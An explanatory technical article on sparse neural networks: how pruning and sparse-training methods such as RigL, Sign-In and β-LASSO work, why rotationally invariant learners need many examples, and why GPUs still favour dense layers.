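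For a whole network with l layers of width d, Pensia and colleagues need a random network with 2l layers and a width of

C·d·ln(d²l/min(ε, δ)).

If the target's weight matrices do not stretch any input, the error is below ε for all inputs of length at most 1. With d = 500, l = 2 and ε = δ = 0.01, the width is about 8,900 times C. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the earlier bound of Malach and colleagues is d⁵l²/ε², or about 10¹⁸ here. The new width grows only slightly faster than d because every unit in the next layer can use the same random hidden units while keeping a different subset of connections to them.

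The logarithm is unavoidable because a random network with N weights has at most 2^N masks. Approximating every linear map of this kind from d inputs to d outputs, to within an error of ε, therefore takes on the order of d² log(1/ε) weights.

Pensia and colleagues tried the method on a trained digit classifier with 397,000 weights and 97.19% accuracy. They gave an optimisation program about 21 random numbers to approximate each weight, and it used about nine on average, or 3.7 million in total. The resulting network had the same accuracy as the original but was larger. The calculation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores and needed the trained weights as targets. Finding a good subnetwork without them is NP-hard in the worst case, so the theorem does not provide a practical replacement for training.

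### Moving connections during training

Training can revise the mask instead of using one fixed in advance. Evci and colleagues' RigL method starts with a random mask and updates it every 100 steps. Each update removes the smallest active weights in each layer, then adds the same number of missing connections where the gradient is largest. The share of active weights replaced starts at 30% and falls to zero about three quarters of the way through training. The new weights start at zero, so adding them does not change the output, but a large gradient means they can reduce the error quickly.

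The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Cost is the number of arithmetic operations in training, relative to ordinary dense training.

| Method | Accuracy, 80% zeros | Cost | Accuracy, 90% zeros | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | 70.6% | 0.23 | 65.8% | 0.10 |
| Smaller dense network | 72.1% | 0.20 | 68.9% | 0.12 |
| RigL | 74.6% | 0.23 | 72.0% | 0.10 |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 75.6% | 0.56 | 73.9% | 0.51 |
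| RigL, five times as many steps | 76.6% | 1.14 | 75.7% | 0.52 |

With 80% zeros and slightly more arithmetic, RigL came within 0.2 points of the dense network's 76.8%, although the dense network was not also trained for longer. A smaller dense network with about the same number of weights did better than a fixed random mask, so sparsity alone was no advantage. The benefit came from moving the connections. When Evci and colleagues started RigL from the solution that the fixed mask had reached, it reached a better one, while more training with the fixed mask did not. RigL did worse than pruning at predicting text one character at a time.

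The computation figures in the table assume that the computer skips every zero. Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) point out in *BARTER* that methods that use masks usually still process the full matrices on standard software. On such a system, running RigL for five times as many steps takes about five times as much computation as dense training.

### Helping a fixed mask learn its signs

Gadhikar and colleagues' method, Sign-In, keeps the mask fixed and makes it easier for weights to change sign. It replaces each surviving weight θ with a product of two trainable numbers, m and w. Weight decay on such a product favours sparsity, but Sign-In counteracts this by regularly resetting the factors, without changing their product, so that m² − w² = β. Each weight then moves at a speed proportional to √(θ² + β), which stays above zero even when θ is zero.

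In the one-unit example, ordinary training from a = −0.5 and w₁ = 0.5 shrinks both weights to zero together. Sign-In solves this case, which spare inputs do not, by using a larger β for a than for w₁, so that a moves faster and can become positive while w₁ is still positive.

It cannot solve the case where w₁ starts negative. Gadhikar and colleagues prove that no continuous way of rewriting the two weights can, because w₁ would have to pass through zero, where the unit's output and both derivatives are zero. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, so it does not rule out methods that change the network in jumps, such as moving connections.

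On a ResNet-50 with a random mask and 90% of its weights set to zero, Sign-In raised accuracy from 71.56% to 72.19%. AC/DC reached 74.75%, so Sign-In closed about a fifth of the gap. Gadhikar and colleagues call closing the rest a hard open problem.

### Sparse training in 2026

Moving connections causes another problem in language models. In *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the loss jumped after each update of the mask, and traced the jumps to the Adam optimiser. Adam's step for each weight is the learning rate times a running average of the gradient, divided by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. For a new connection with gradient g, these averages start at about 0.1g and 0.001g², so the first step is 0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2 times the learning rate, while established weights usually move by less than the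 learning rate.

Their method, SMET, corrects the averages for each connection's age and raises its learning rate gradually from zero. It also divides the overall learning rate by the square root of the share of weights kept, which doubles the rate when a quarter of the weights remain. These changes removed the jumps in a model with 240 million parameters and gave better results than earlier methods that move connections. Xiao and colleagues report that larger models with high sparsity perform marginally worse than densely trained ones. SMET stores gradients and optimiser data only for active weights, so it saves memory even when training is no faster.

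BARTER reduces training time on ordinary hardware by moving whole units between layers. It removes a unit that contributes little and copies a useful one in another layer, splitting the useful unit's outgoing weights between it and its copy so that the output hardly changes. In image classifiers, it ran up to 6.29 times as fast as methods that use masks, with competitive accuracy. It gains this speed by giving up sparse wiring, since every layer stays small and dense and training determines only its width.

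## Does knowing the right graph in advance save training data?

Pruning and sparse training have to find their graph. Someone who already knows which inputs matter can connect only those, leaving fewer weights to learn. This can require far less training data than an ordinary dense network, but the saving can be much smaller compared with a method that searches for sparse solutions.

In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) studied logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into the probability that the answer is yes. If only a few of the d inputs matter, the number of examples that logistic regression with an L1 penalty needs grows only logarithmically with d. Ng also proved a lower bound for rotationally invariant learners, which include ordinary neural networks. For any such learner, there is a problem that takes on the order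 of d/ε examples to learn to an error rate of ε, even though the answer depends only on whether the first input exceeds a threshold.

Ng tested L1 and L2 penalties on logistic regression with 100 examples and up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which mattered. With L1, the error stayed very low as the number of inputs grew. With L2, which keeps logistic regression rotationally invariant, the error rapidly approached 50%, the error rate of guessing.

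### Rotating the inputs

The d inputs of an example can be treated as the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. A learner is rotationally invariant if applying the same rotation to every training and test point leaves its predictions unchanged. A rotation mixes the inputs. For example, rotating the plane of two inputs by 45 degrees replaces them with (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. A target that depends on one input is therefore exactly as hard for a rotationally invariant learner as one that depends on a particular mixture of all of them.

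Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, prove that a network has this rotational symmetry if its first layer is fully connected and gradient descent trains it from suitable starting weights. Each first-layer unit computes a total w·x, which stays the same if we rotate w and x together. For example, weights (3, 4) and inputs (2, 1) give 10, and a quarter turn changes them to (−4, 3) and (−1, 2), which give the same total.

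For each example, gradient descent changes a first-layer unit's weights w by a multiple of the input x, and that multiple depends on the inputs only through the first layer's weighted sums. Rotating all the inputs and the starting weights together leaves those sums unchanged. Every update then rotates in the same way, so the network's outputs stay the same at every step. If the starting weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and equal variance, the rotated weights are exactly as likely as the original ones. The predictions therefore have the same distribution even if we rotate only the inputs.

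The later layers can have any structure, including skip connections, convolutions and masks, as long as they receive the inputs only through the first layer. Weight decay preserves the symmetry because rotating a list of weights doesn't change its sum of squares. Very small starting values preserve it too. They led to sparse solutions in Woodworth and colleagues' two-weight model, but each input in that model had its own pair of factors. In a fully connected layer, small starting values may favour solutions that use few directions, but they cannot favour the directions of the original inputs.

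### One relevant input among 1,000

Suppose there are 1,000 independent inputs, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is x₁, without noise. After k training examples, with k below 1,000, we can write a new input as x = p + q, where p is a combination of the training inputs and q is perpendicular to all of them. Reversing q is a reflection that leaves every training input where it is, and the symmetry argument covers reflections as well as rotations. The prediction ŷ therefore has the same distribution for p + q as for p − q, although the correct answers are p₁ + q₁ and p₁ − q₁. The squared error, averaged over the two, is

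½(ŷ − p₁ − q₁)² + ½(ŷ − p₁ + q₁)² = (ŷ − p₁)² + q₁² ≥ q₁².

The training inputs span k of the 1,000 dimensions, so the average of q₁² is 1 − k/1,000. The expected squared error on new inputs is at least 0.9 after 100 examples and at least 0.5 after 500, compared with 1 for always answering 0. Warmuth and colleagues prove an equivalent bound and show that ordinary least squares attains it exactly. No network with a fully connected first layer, trained in this way, can therefore beat ordinary least squares on this problem.

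Suppose someone can narrow the candidates to ten inputs and removes the connections from the other 990. Least squares then finds the target exactly from ten examples instead of 1,000. A method that looks for a single matching input needs only one example, even without removing any connections, because it can check which of the 1,000 inputs equals the label. Minimising the L1 norm takes more, on the order of ln 1,000 ≈ 7 examples, ignoring constants.

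This lower bound falls to zero once there are as many examples as inputs. The parity network of Merrill and colleagues had 40 inputs and was trained on 1,000 examples, so the bound doesn't rule out its finding the three relevant bits.

### Choices that break the symmetry

The "spindly" network in the title of Warmuth and colleagues connects each input to the output by its own chain of two edges. Both edges have the same weight uᵢ, so the input's overall weight is uᵢ². In earlier work, Amid and Warmuth had proved that gradient descent on this network reaches an expected squared error of about (log d)/k after k examples, for inputs between 0 and 1. For a problem with inputs of 0 and 1 and a single relevant input, the 2020 paper proves that every rotationally invariant learner has an error of at least

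¼(1 − k/(d − 1)).

With 1,024 inputs and 100 examples, that is 0.23, almost the same as the 0.25 from always answering ½. The figure for the spindly network is about 0.07.

The spindly network's graph contains no information about which input matters, because every input has the same chain. Merging each chain into a single edge gives an ordinary linear unit that can compute the same functions, but gradient descent on it is rotationally invariant. The saving in training data comes from splitting each weight into factors, as in the two-weight model.

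*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) lists which training choices preserve which symmetries. The table adds the spindly network and a hand-wired first layer to that list. The last column covers a weaker symmetry, in which predictions stay the same if we reorder every example's inputs in the same way.

| Choice | Unaffected by rotating the inputs | Unaffected by reordering the inputs |
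|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, normal starting weights, L2 penalty or none | Yes | Yes |
| L1 penalty | No | Yes |
| Adam or AdaGrad | No | Yes |
| Independent starting weights that are not normal | No | Yes |
| A two-edge chain for each input | No | Yes |
| A first layer wired to particular inputs | No | No |

Adam breaks rotational invariance because it scales the step for each weight separately, so its path depends on the choice of axes. The proof that the network needs many examples therefore doesn't apply to Adam, but Adam may still not be good at picking out relevant inputs, which an L1 penalty does well.

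### Convolutional wiring

In a convolutional network, each unit in the first layer receives only a small patch of the input, and units at different positions share the same weights. Li and colleagues compare such networks with fully connected ones on a task with 2d normally distributed input values. The correct label is "yes" when the squares of the first d values have a larger sum than the squares of the last d. Any rotationally invariant learner needs on the order of d² examples to get below a fixed error rate, while the number a suitable convolutional network needs does not depend on d.

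The d² arises because a rotationally invariant learner that can learn this task can also learn every rotated version of it from the same number of examples. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, or 499,500 for d = 1,000, and the number of clearly different versions of the task grows exponentially with the number of angles. Each yes-or-no label gives at most one bit, so telling the versions apart takes on the order of d² labels. This single task is hard for every rotationally invariant learner, whereas the hard problem in Ng's theorem may depend on the learner.

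A regression version has explicit constants. There are d inputs, and the target is α₁x₁² + … + α_d x_d² with unknown coefficients. To bring the squared error down to a fraction ε of what always answering 0 would give, a rotationally invariant learner needs at least

(d(d + 3)/2)(1 − ε) − 1

examples for some choice of coefficients. A convolutional network needs at most d. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the numbers are 451,349 and 1,000.

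These convolutional networks have most of the answer built in. In the regression task, the network squares every input, so training only has to set the d output weights. In the yes-or-no task, it also adds up the squares in each half, which leaves two output weights and a bias to learn. The comparison is therefore between a dense network and one designed for the task. Li and colleagues also trained standard networks on a similar task, deciding whether the first colour channel of a CIFAR-10 photograph has a larger norm than the second. Convolutional networks again generalised consistently better than fully connected ones, even though the fully connected ones had thousands of units per layer.

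Optimisers and penalties that break rotational invariance usually still leave the learner unaffected by the order of its inputs, which can also increase the number of training examples it needs. In one task, two pixels in a ring of d black pixels are turned white, either next to each other or with one black pixel between them. Li and colleagues prove that any such learner needs at least d/10 examples to tell the two cases apart with an error rate of 25%. Exchanging two pixels that were never white in training leaves the training set unchanged, but it can turn an adjacent pair in a new image into a separated one. With 1,000 pixels, the learner needs at least 100 examples, while nine are enough for a convolutional network to succeed with 99% probability. An L1 penalty helps to find a few relevant inputs, but it contains no information about which pixels are neighbours.

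### Searching for the mask

A learner may also know that the right graph is sparse without knowing which edges it contains. In the earlier example of a network that keeps 1,000 of its million weights, the mask made up about 40% of the description. In bounds based on description length, the number of examples needed for a given guarantee is proportional to that length, so supplying the mask in advance reduces the number needed by about 40%. Neyshabur (2020) proves a bound of this type for networks found by architecture search in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*. Each nonzero weight adds an amount to the bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of slots.

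Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, analysed a learner that is given a limit on the number of nonzero weights but no mask. It chooses the network with the smallest training error among networks within the limit whose weights lie between −1 and 1. The training data are noisy values of a sparse compositional function. If each small function in the composition is Lipschitz and takes at most t inputs, the expected squared error after training on n examples falls like n^(−2/(2+t)), up to logarithmic factors.

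For a function that combines 64 inputs in pairs, the rate is n^(−1/2), so four times as many examples halve the error. For general Lipschitz functions of 64 variables, the best possible rate is n^(−1/33), so halving the error takes 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) times as many examples. Schmidt-Hieber also proves that, under mild conditions, no method can improve on the compositional rate by more than logarithmic factors.

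Fast rates do not require sparsity, although results of this kind suggested that they did. Kohler and Langer (2020), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, prove the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the training error is minimised over all networks of a given width and depth, with no limit on the number of nonzero weights. Langer (2018), in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network*, proves a similar result for sigmoid units, which have a smooth S-shaped activation function.

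Both sides limit the number of adjustable weights to about the same value, so they disagree less than they seem to. With n = 1 million examples and two-input functions, Schmidt-Hieber allows about 14,000 nonzero weights, ignoring constants. The layers are at least 1,000 units wide, so a single pair of neighbouring layers has at least a million possible weights, nearly all of which must be zero. Kohler and Langer use dense layers about n^(1/4) ≈ 32 units wide, with about 1,000 weights between neighbouring layers. With on the order of log n layers, the total is again about 14,000. Neither theorem covers networks with far more nonzero weights than examples.

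The ignored constants are large. For a single Lipschitz function of two inputs, Kohler and Langer's construction needs at least 1,024·M² units per layer to reach an error of order 1/M². They did not try to minimise this number.

The two learners also differ in how well they cope with irrelevant inputs, which the rates don't show. The statistical part of Schmidt-Hieber's error bound depends on the number of inputs d only through its logarithm. Kohler and Langer leave the first-layer weights unrestricted, so the set of networks they search contains every rotated version of each member. Their minimiser is therefore rotationally invariant, provided it breaks ties without regard to the input axes. The lower bound of 1 − k/d then applies to it, even when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, which meets their requirement that inputs be bounded. With 1,000 inputs, this learner needs close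 to 1,000 examples to learn the target x₁ accurately. That doesn't contradict their theorem, which treats d as fixed and holds once n is large enough. Limiting the number of nonzero weights is therefore unnecessary for the rate in n, but it can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when most inputs are irrelevant.

### Ideal minimisers and gradient descent

Both theorems concern the network with the lowest training error in the allowed set, which gradient descent may not find. Kohler and Langer argue that dense networks are much easier to implement. They include a few lines of Python that fit one with Adam, but their proof doesn't cover the network Adam finds.

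Schmidt-Hieber's analysis includes a term Δ for the expected difference between the training error a method reaches and the lowest possible in the allowed set. If Δ is small compared with the statistical rate, it does no harm. Otherwise, the error on new data lies between two constant multiples of Δ. Schmidt-Hieber leaves open how fast Δ shrinks for stochastic gradient descent. The lower bounds for rotationally invariant learners are more directly relevant to practice, because they apply to whatever gradient descent finds, at any stage of training.

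### Limiting the norm instead of the number of weights

The limit that Huang and colleagues place on the product of the layers' norms also allows networks with more weights than examples. With weight matrices A_ℓ and lists of biases b_ℓ, the constraint is

‖A_D‖ · Π √(‖A_ℓ‖² + ‖b_ℓ‖² + 1) ≤ K,

where the product runs over all the layers below the last. For such networks, the statistical error is at most of order K/√n. This bound does not depend on the width, so extra units do not weaken it.

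The learner minimises the training error under this constraint without being given the target's DAG, but the choice of depth and K depends on the DAG's number of levels and the smoothness of its functions. A larger K reduces the approximation error but increases the statistical error. For the function that combines 64 inputs in pairs through six levels of Lipschitz functions, the squared approximation error is of order K^(−1/18). Setting this equal to K/√n gives K = n^(9/19) and a total error of order n^(−1/38).

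At this rate, halving the guaranteed error takes 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) times as many examples. The rate is slower than the classical n^(−1/33) for Lipschitz functions of 64 variables with no compositional structure. With more inputs, the compositional rate becomes faster than the classical one. For 128 inputs combined in pairs, the guarantee is n^(−1/44), compared with n^(−1/65) for the classical rate.

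Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are slower than those based on counting weights, and that nobody knows whether their own rates are the best possible. The theorem shows that a network of unlimited width can benefit from the structure of the target as the number of inputs grows. It does not establish that such a network needs few examples in practice, and it also concerns an ideal minimiser. Rotating the inputs does not change the constraint either, so this learner has the same difficulty singling out one input among many.

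### Learning local connections from images

Photographs are a practical test because convolutional networks are known to work well on them. Neyshabur separated two features of convolution, local connections and weight sharing, by training three versions of each network. The convolutional version connects units to small patches and shares weights between positions. The locally connected version keeps the patches but gives every position its own weights. The fully connected version has all possible connections between neighbouring layers. The shallow networks have one layer of the type being tested and the deep networks have eight, and both end with two ordinary dense layers. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 passes through the data.

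| Connections | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 87.05% | 89.79% |
| Local, without shared weights | 85.86% | 86.07% |
| Fully connected | 78.63% | 63.62% |

In the shallow networks, local wiring accounts for 7.2 percentage points of the 8.4-point gap between the fully connected and convolutional versions, and weight sharing accounts for only 1.2. In the deep networks, local wiring accounts for 22.5 points and weight sharing for 3.7. Most of the advantage of convolution in this experiment therefore comes from choosing the right sparse graph.

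Both fully connected networks can represent their convolutional counterparts exactly, but ordinary training did not find equally good solutions. Neyshabur cites d'Ascoli and colleagues (2019), who embedded convolutional networks in fully connected ones and found that gradient descent has difficulty reaching the weights that express convolutions.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each, so the linear lower bound no longer applies. But the bound for sums of squares would still require millions of examples with that many inputs, so a rotationally invariant network may not have enough data even when there are more images than inputs. Longer training helped the shallow network. Its fully connected version was 11.4 points behind the convolutional one after 400 passes and 8.4 points behind after 4,000.

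Neyshabur then tried to learn the local wiring with β-LASSO. Each training step moves the weights down the gradient of the error plus an L1 penalty of strength λ, then sets every weight with magnitude below βλ to zero. With β = 50, this cut-off is much more aggressive than ordinary soft thresholding. A zeroed weight can return only if a single gradient step moves it past the cut-off.

The table compares the shallow fully connected network with its locally connected counterpart on three image datasets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of photographs, and SVHN has images of house numbers.

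| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary training | 78.63% | 51.43% | 91.80% |
| Fully connected, β-LASSO with β = 0 | 82.45% | 55.58% | 93.80% |
| Fully connected, β-LASSO with β = 50 | 85.19% | 59.56% | 94.07% |
| Locally connected, ordinary training | 85.86% | 62.03% | 93.98% |

On CIFAR-10, β-LASSO closed about nine tenths of the gap, and on SVHN it closed all of it. The first layer kept fewer nonzero weights than the locally connected network has, and less than 8% of the fully connected total. Each unit's surviving connections were concentrated in a small region of the image but skipped some pixels within it, perhaps because immediate neighbours carry nearly the same information. Ordinary training gave neighbouring pixels similar weights but left the connections dense.

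β-LASSO contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, and rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would not change its accuracy. It can learn local wiring because nearby pixels in photographs have related values, and the training images reveal this. The images were not the only source of information, however. The training also used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. If the alterations include shifts or rotations, they depend on where each pixel is, so some knowledge of the right graph may have entered through the training data.

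## Why are large networks still built from dense layers?

If 95% of a network's weights are zero, it needs only a twentieth of the multiplications, but it may still run more slowly than the dense version on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that trains and runs most large networks. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) measured this on one layer of a billion-weight language model and found that when the zeros were in random positions, the extra work of handling them was prohibitive.

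### How a GPU multiplies a dense layer

To explain why their sparse language models run so slowly, Gao and colleagues compare the speeds of different circuits in an H100 GPU. Its tensor cores, which are circuits built to multiply matrices, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. All its other circuits together can do about 60 trillion.

To use the tensor cores, a program divides the weight matrix into rectangular tiles. The chip copies a tile of weights and a tile of inputs from its main memory into a small, fast memory, multiplies the two, and adds the result to a running total. For example, a tile of 128 × 128 weights and the matching inputs from 256 examples contain 49,152 numbers, and computing their product takes 4.2 million multiplications. That is about 85 multiplications for every number copied, which is enough to keep the tensor cores busy.

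### Why scattered zeros save little time

The chip can skip a tile only if every weight in it is zero. Even with tiles as small as 16 × 16, which hold 256 weights each, only 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 7.6% of tiles are empty when 99% of the weights are zero, in random positions. When 90% are zero, about two tiles in a trillion are empty.

The other circuits can handle weights one at a time and skip every zero, but they are about 16 times slower. Even if skipping took no time, they would beat the tensor cores only if fewer than one weight in 16 were nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that they were faster only when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero. A different chip would not remove the problem entirely, because sending each weight separately to the right arithmetic circuit requires extra wiring, and a dense design can use that space for more arithmetic.

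Storing scattered weights also requires recording their positions. If each nonzero weight takes 16 bits and its position another 16, a matrix with half its weights at zero takes as much memory as a dense one. Marking each entry as zero or nonzero with a single bit instead reduces the average from 16 bits per entry to 9, but the chip has to decode those marks before it can multiply.

Memory matters most when a language model writes an answer, because the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to read its weights from memory again for each one, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Scattered zeros are therefore most likely to help at this stage. But *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that no earlier program for multiplying sparse matrices could beat dense multiplication when about half the weights were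 zero.

### Two nonzero weights in every four

NVIDIA's recent GPUs can skip zeros in one regular pattern, known as 2:4 sparsity. In each row of the weight matrix, at most two of every four consecutive weights may be nonzero. For the weights (0, 3, 0, −1), the chip stores 3 and −1 with their positions, selects the second and fourth inputs, and does two multiplications instead of four. This can at most double the speed.

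Engineers can also speed up a layer by storing its numbers in fewer bits. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) compared the two methods on the layers of a language model with eight billion weights. The table gives speeds relative to dense layers with 8-bit numbers, so a figure below 1 means a slower layer.

| GPU | 2:4 pattern, 16-bit numbers | 2:4 pattern, 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| L40S | 0.89 | 1.65 |
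| H100 | 0.74 | 1.42 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 0.84 | 1.33 |

Switching a dense 16-bit network to 8 bits speeds it up more than adding the 2:4 pattern does, and loses less accuracy. The 16-bit layers with the pattern had 5 to 16 times the error of dense 8-bit layers. The pattern is useful mainly when a chip offers no lower precision. On an H100, a retrained 8-bit model with the 2:4 pattern processed prompts 27% faster than its dense counterpart and did about as well on school mathematics problems. However, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, removed support for the pattern in 2026 because few people used it.

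The gain also depends on how much work the chip does at once. *SlideSparse* (2026) puts the break-even point at about 1,024 rows of input, below which the overhead takes more time than sparsity saves. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports that sparse multiplication on a B200 GPU is up to twice as fast as dense for large inputs, but sometimes slower for small ones. In *Mind the Approximation* (2026), an image model with the 2:4 pattern ran at 0.8 times its dense speed on an A100 and 0.5 times on an H100.

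Lu and colleagues sped up multiplication with scattered zeros by fitting the weights into this pattern, which allows two nonzero weights in each group of four. If half the weights are zero at random, some groups have three or four nonzero weights and others have one or none. On average, 18.75% of the nonzero weights do not fit in their own group. The program stores most of these in empty places in other groups and moves them back just before multiplying. It was the first to beat dense multiplication on an H100 at this level of sparsity, but only for small batches, such as when a model writes answers for 16 or 32 users. It was still slower for long prompts.

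### Blocks, convolutions and experts

A GPU can skip zeros easily if they fill whole blocks. *Insum* (2025) tested matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 weights with the zeros in blocks of 32 × 32. Its program became faster than dense multiplication when about 25% of the blocks were zero, while an earlier program needed about 40%. Speed also depends heavily on the software. In the tests of *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models*, the built-in block-sparse code of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, was slower than dense multiplication even with 95% zeros, while a custom program was faster.

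Larger gains are possible on long inputs. *AsyncSparse* (2026) processed a prompt of 64,000 tokens 2.66 times as fast as a dense model, with 90% of the blocks in its feedforward layers set to zero. Part of this gain came from skipping some comparisons between tokens.

Convolutional layers are sparse too, but their pattern is so regular that a program can turn them into a dense multiplication. For a 32 × 32 image and 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, the layer written as one large matrix has 1,024 inputs and 65,536 outputs. That makes 67 million entries, of which less than 1% are nonzero. A program can instead copy each of the 1,024 patches into a row of nine numbers and multiply the resulting table by a dense 9 × 64 matrix, which takes about 590,000 multiplications instead of 67 million. *A Novel Compiler Transformation for Fast Sparse Matrix Multiplication in GPUs* (2025) uses the same rearrangement,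 called im2col, for the layers of ResNet-50.

Mixture-of-experts models skip work in even larger pieces. They contain many separate dense subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Nearly all the weights are nonzero, but most are idle for any one token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that making these models sparser, so that each token uses a smaller share of the weights, lowered the achievable loss for every amount of arithmetic. These models save arithmetic but not memory, because the computer still has to store all the experts.

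### Dense layers as a relaxed search for a graph

Hardware is not the only reason to use dense layers. They also make it possible to search for a graph by gradient descent.

Much of what we observe has a few causes that interact in simple ways. A video may have millions of pixels, but a few moving objects explain most of what changes from one frame to the next. A sparse graph could represent such causes, but learning one directly is difficult because each edge is either present or absent, so gradient descent cannot move from one graph to another in small steps.

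A continuous relaxation includes every possible edge and replaces the yes-or-no choice about each one with a weight that can change smoothly. The weight determines how much the edge matters. The functions at the nodes are also unknown, so weighted sums with a fixed activation function stand in for them, and the result is an ordinary dense network.

Replacing a sparse network with a dense one does not raise the lowest possible training error, because any weight can still be zero. But the network is no longer sparse by design, so penalties or pruning have to restore the sparsity.

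The argument is a good reason to search with dense layers, but not to keep the finished network dense. It also doesn't account for training data, since ordinary gradient descent on a dense first layer can need far more examples to single out a relevant input. And it depends on current tools, so better methods for discrete optimisation, or chips that handled scattered zeros well, would weaken it.

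A small, tidy graph may also not be enough. Language models keep improving smoothly as they grow, which suggests that there are many finer details beyond the few main causes, and a graph with only the main causes would miss them.

### Experiments on irregular graphs

Xie, Kirillov and colleagues tried randomly wired networks for image recognition in 2019, but each node in their graphs was a whole group of operations. Boccato and colleagues used graphs of single units in 2023. Their networks had 128 units and 732 edges, and the graphs came from three standard recipes:

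- random graphs, in which every pair of units is equally likely to be connected;
- small-world graphs, which start as a ring of neighbours and have some edges moved at random;
- scale-free graphs, in which a few units have very many connections.

The researchers compared the graphs with a dense layered network of the same size, with 3 inputs, 122 hidden units in one layer and 3 outputs. The task was to classify points on a curved surface in three dimensions. The researchers cut each surface into strips and assigned the strips to three classes, using more strips to make the task harder. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for each type of graph and trained 15 networks of each type.

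At the two hardest levels, the layered networks were always the least accurate, by a statistically significant margin. The three kinds of irregular graph did not differ significantly, which suggests that the particular wiring mattered little. Depth is an obvious alternative explanation for the layered networks' lower accuracy, because they had only one hidden layer while the irregular graphs had longer paths. A dense network with two hidden layers of 24 units has 720 weights, and one with 20 hidden layers of six units has 720 weights and 126 units in total. Comparing the irregular graphs with dense networks like these would help separate the effect of irregular wiring from that of depth.

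Boccato and colleagues mention that earlier results were inconsistent. For example, in a 2007 study of a chemical process, a layered network had a lower error than a scale-free one. In later tests on graphs of up to 26 units, a different design performed best on each task.

Irregular graphs are also slower. A network with one hidden layer needs two matrix multiplications, whereas an irregular graph needs one for each level of its longest path, and each can start only after the previous one finishes. In *4Ward*, Boccato and colleagues timed random graphs of 64 to 1,024 units. Computing a whole level at once was up to 2.8 times as fast as computing one unit at a time. The advantage was greatest for the sparsest graphs and disappeared when nearly all the units were connected, because each level then contained about one unit.

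### Sparse language models at equal training compute

A fair test of sparsity in large models has to compare sparse and dense models trained with the same amount of computation, because a dense model usually improves with more data.

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, trained 48 language models of different sizes, with up to 87.5% of their weights at zero. Each began dense and went through gradual magnitude pruning between 25% and 75% of the way through training. The researchers fitted the loss with the formula

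L = (a(1 − S)^b + c)·N^(−0.245) + (d/D)^0.203 + 0.651,

where S is the share of zeros, N the number of nonzero weights and D the number of training tokens. For these models, a = 16.8, b = 0.722, c = 45 and d = 690 million. Sparsity appears only in the first term, so it helps by the same factor at every model size and does not change the benefit of more data.

When 75% of its weights are zero, a sparse model should match a dense model with 2.16 times as many weights as the sparse model has nonzero ones, if both train on the same data. For example, a sparse model with 85 million nonzero weights should match a dense one with 184 million. But the sparse model starts training with 340 million weights. If the hardware skips zeros as soon as they appear, training takes 2.125 times as much compute per token as training a dense model with 85 million weights. If the hardware multiplies the zeros, it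 takes four times as much.

We can use the formula to compare the sparse model with a dense model of the same final size, trained on more data with the same amount of computation.

| Model | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million nonzero weights, 75% zeros | 16 billion | 1.763 |
| Dense, 85 million weights, equal compute if hardware skips zeros | 34 billion | 1.809 |
| Dense, 85 million weights, equal compute if hardware multiplies zeros | 64 billion | 1.755 |

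The sparse model is better if the hardware skips zeros, and slightly worse if it does not. Longer training favours sparsity, because a small dense model gains less and less from more data. Frantar and colleagues report that, on hardware that skips zeros, 50% sparsity becomes the best choice for language models at less than three times the training length that makes the best use of computation for a dense model. On other hardware, training has to be about 70 times that length.

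In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler rule, in which the loss depends on the average number of active weights over training. They trained sparse models with 20% to 80% zeros and matched each with a dense model of the same average size. The final losses were similar, including for models with more than a billion weights. The rule implies that sparsity does not lower the loss for a given amount of training computation, but does leave a smaller model at the end. Like the 34-billion-token row above, this measure of computation counts only active weights, although the computer also multiplied the zeros in the actual runs.

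For the pruning schedule of Frantar and colleagues, the rule gives the same result as their formula when 75% of the weights are zero, but not at the other sparsity levels. The table gives the size of the equivalent dense network as a multiple of the number of nonzero weights.

| Zeros | Formula of Frantar and colleagues | Rule of Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.38 |
| 75% | 2.16 | 2.13 |
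| 87.5% | 2.63 | 3.63 |

The last row is outside the range that Jin and colleagues tested. The formula is probably more reliable there because it was fitted to models with that many zeros.

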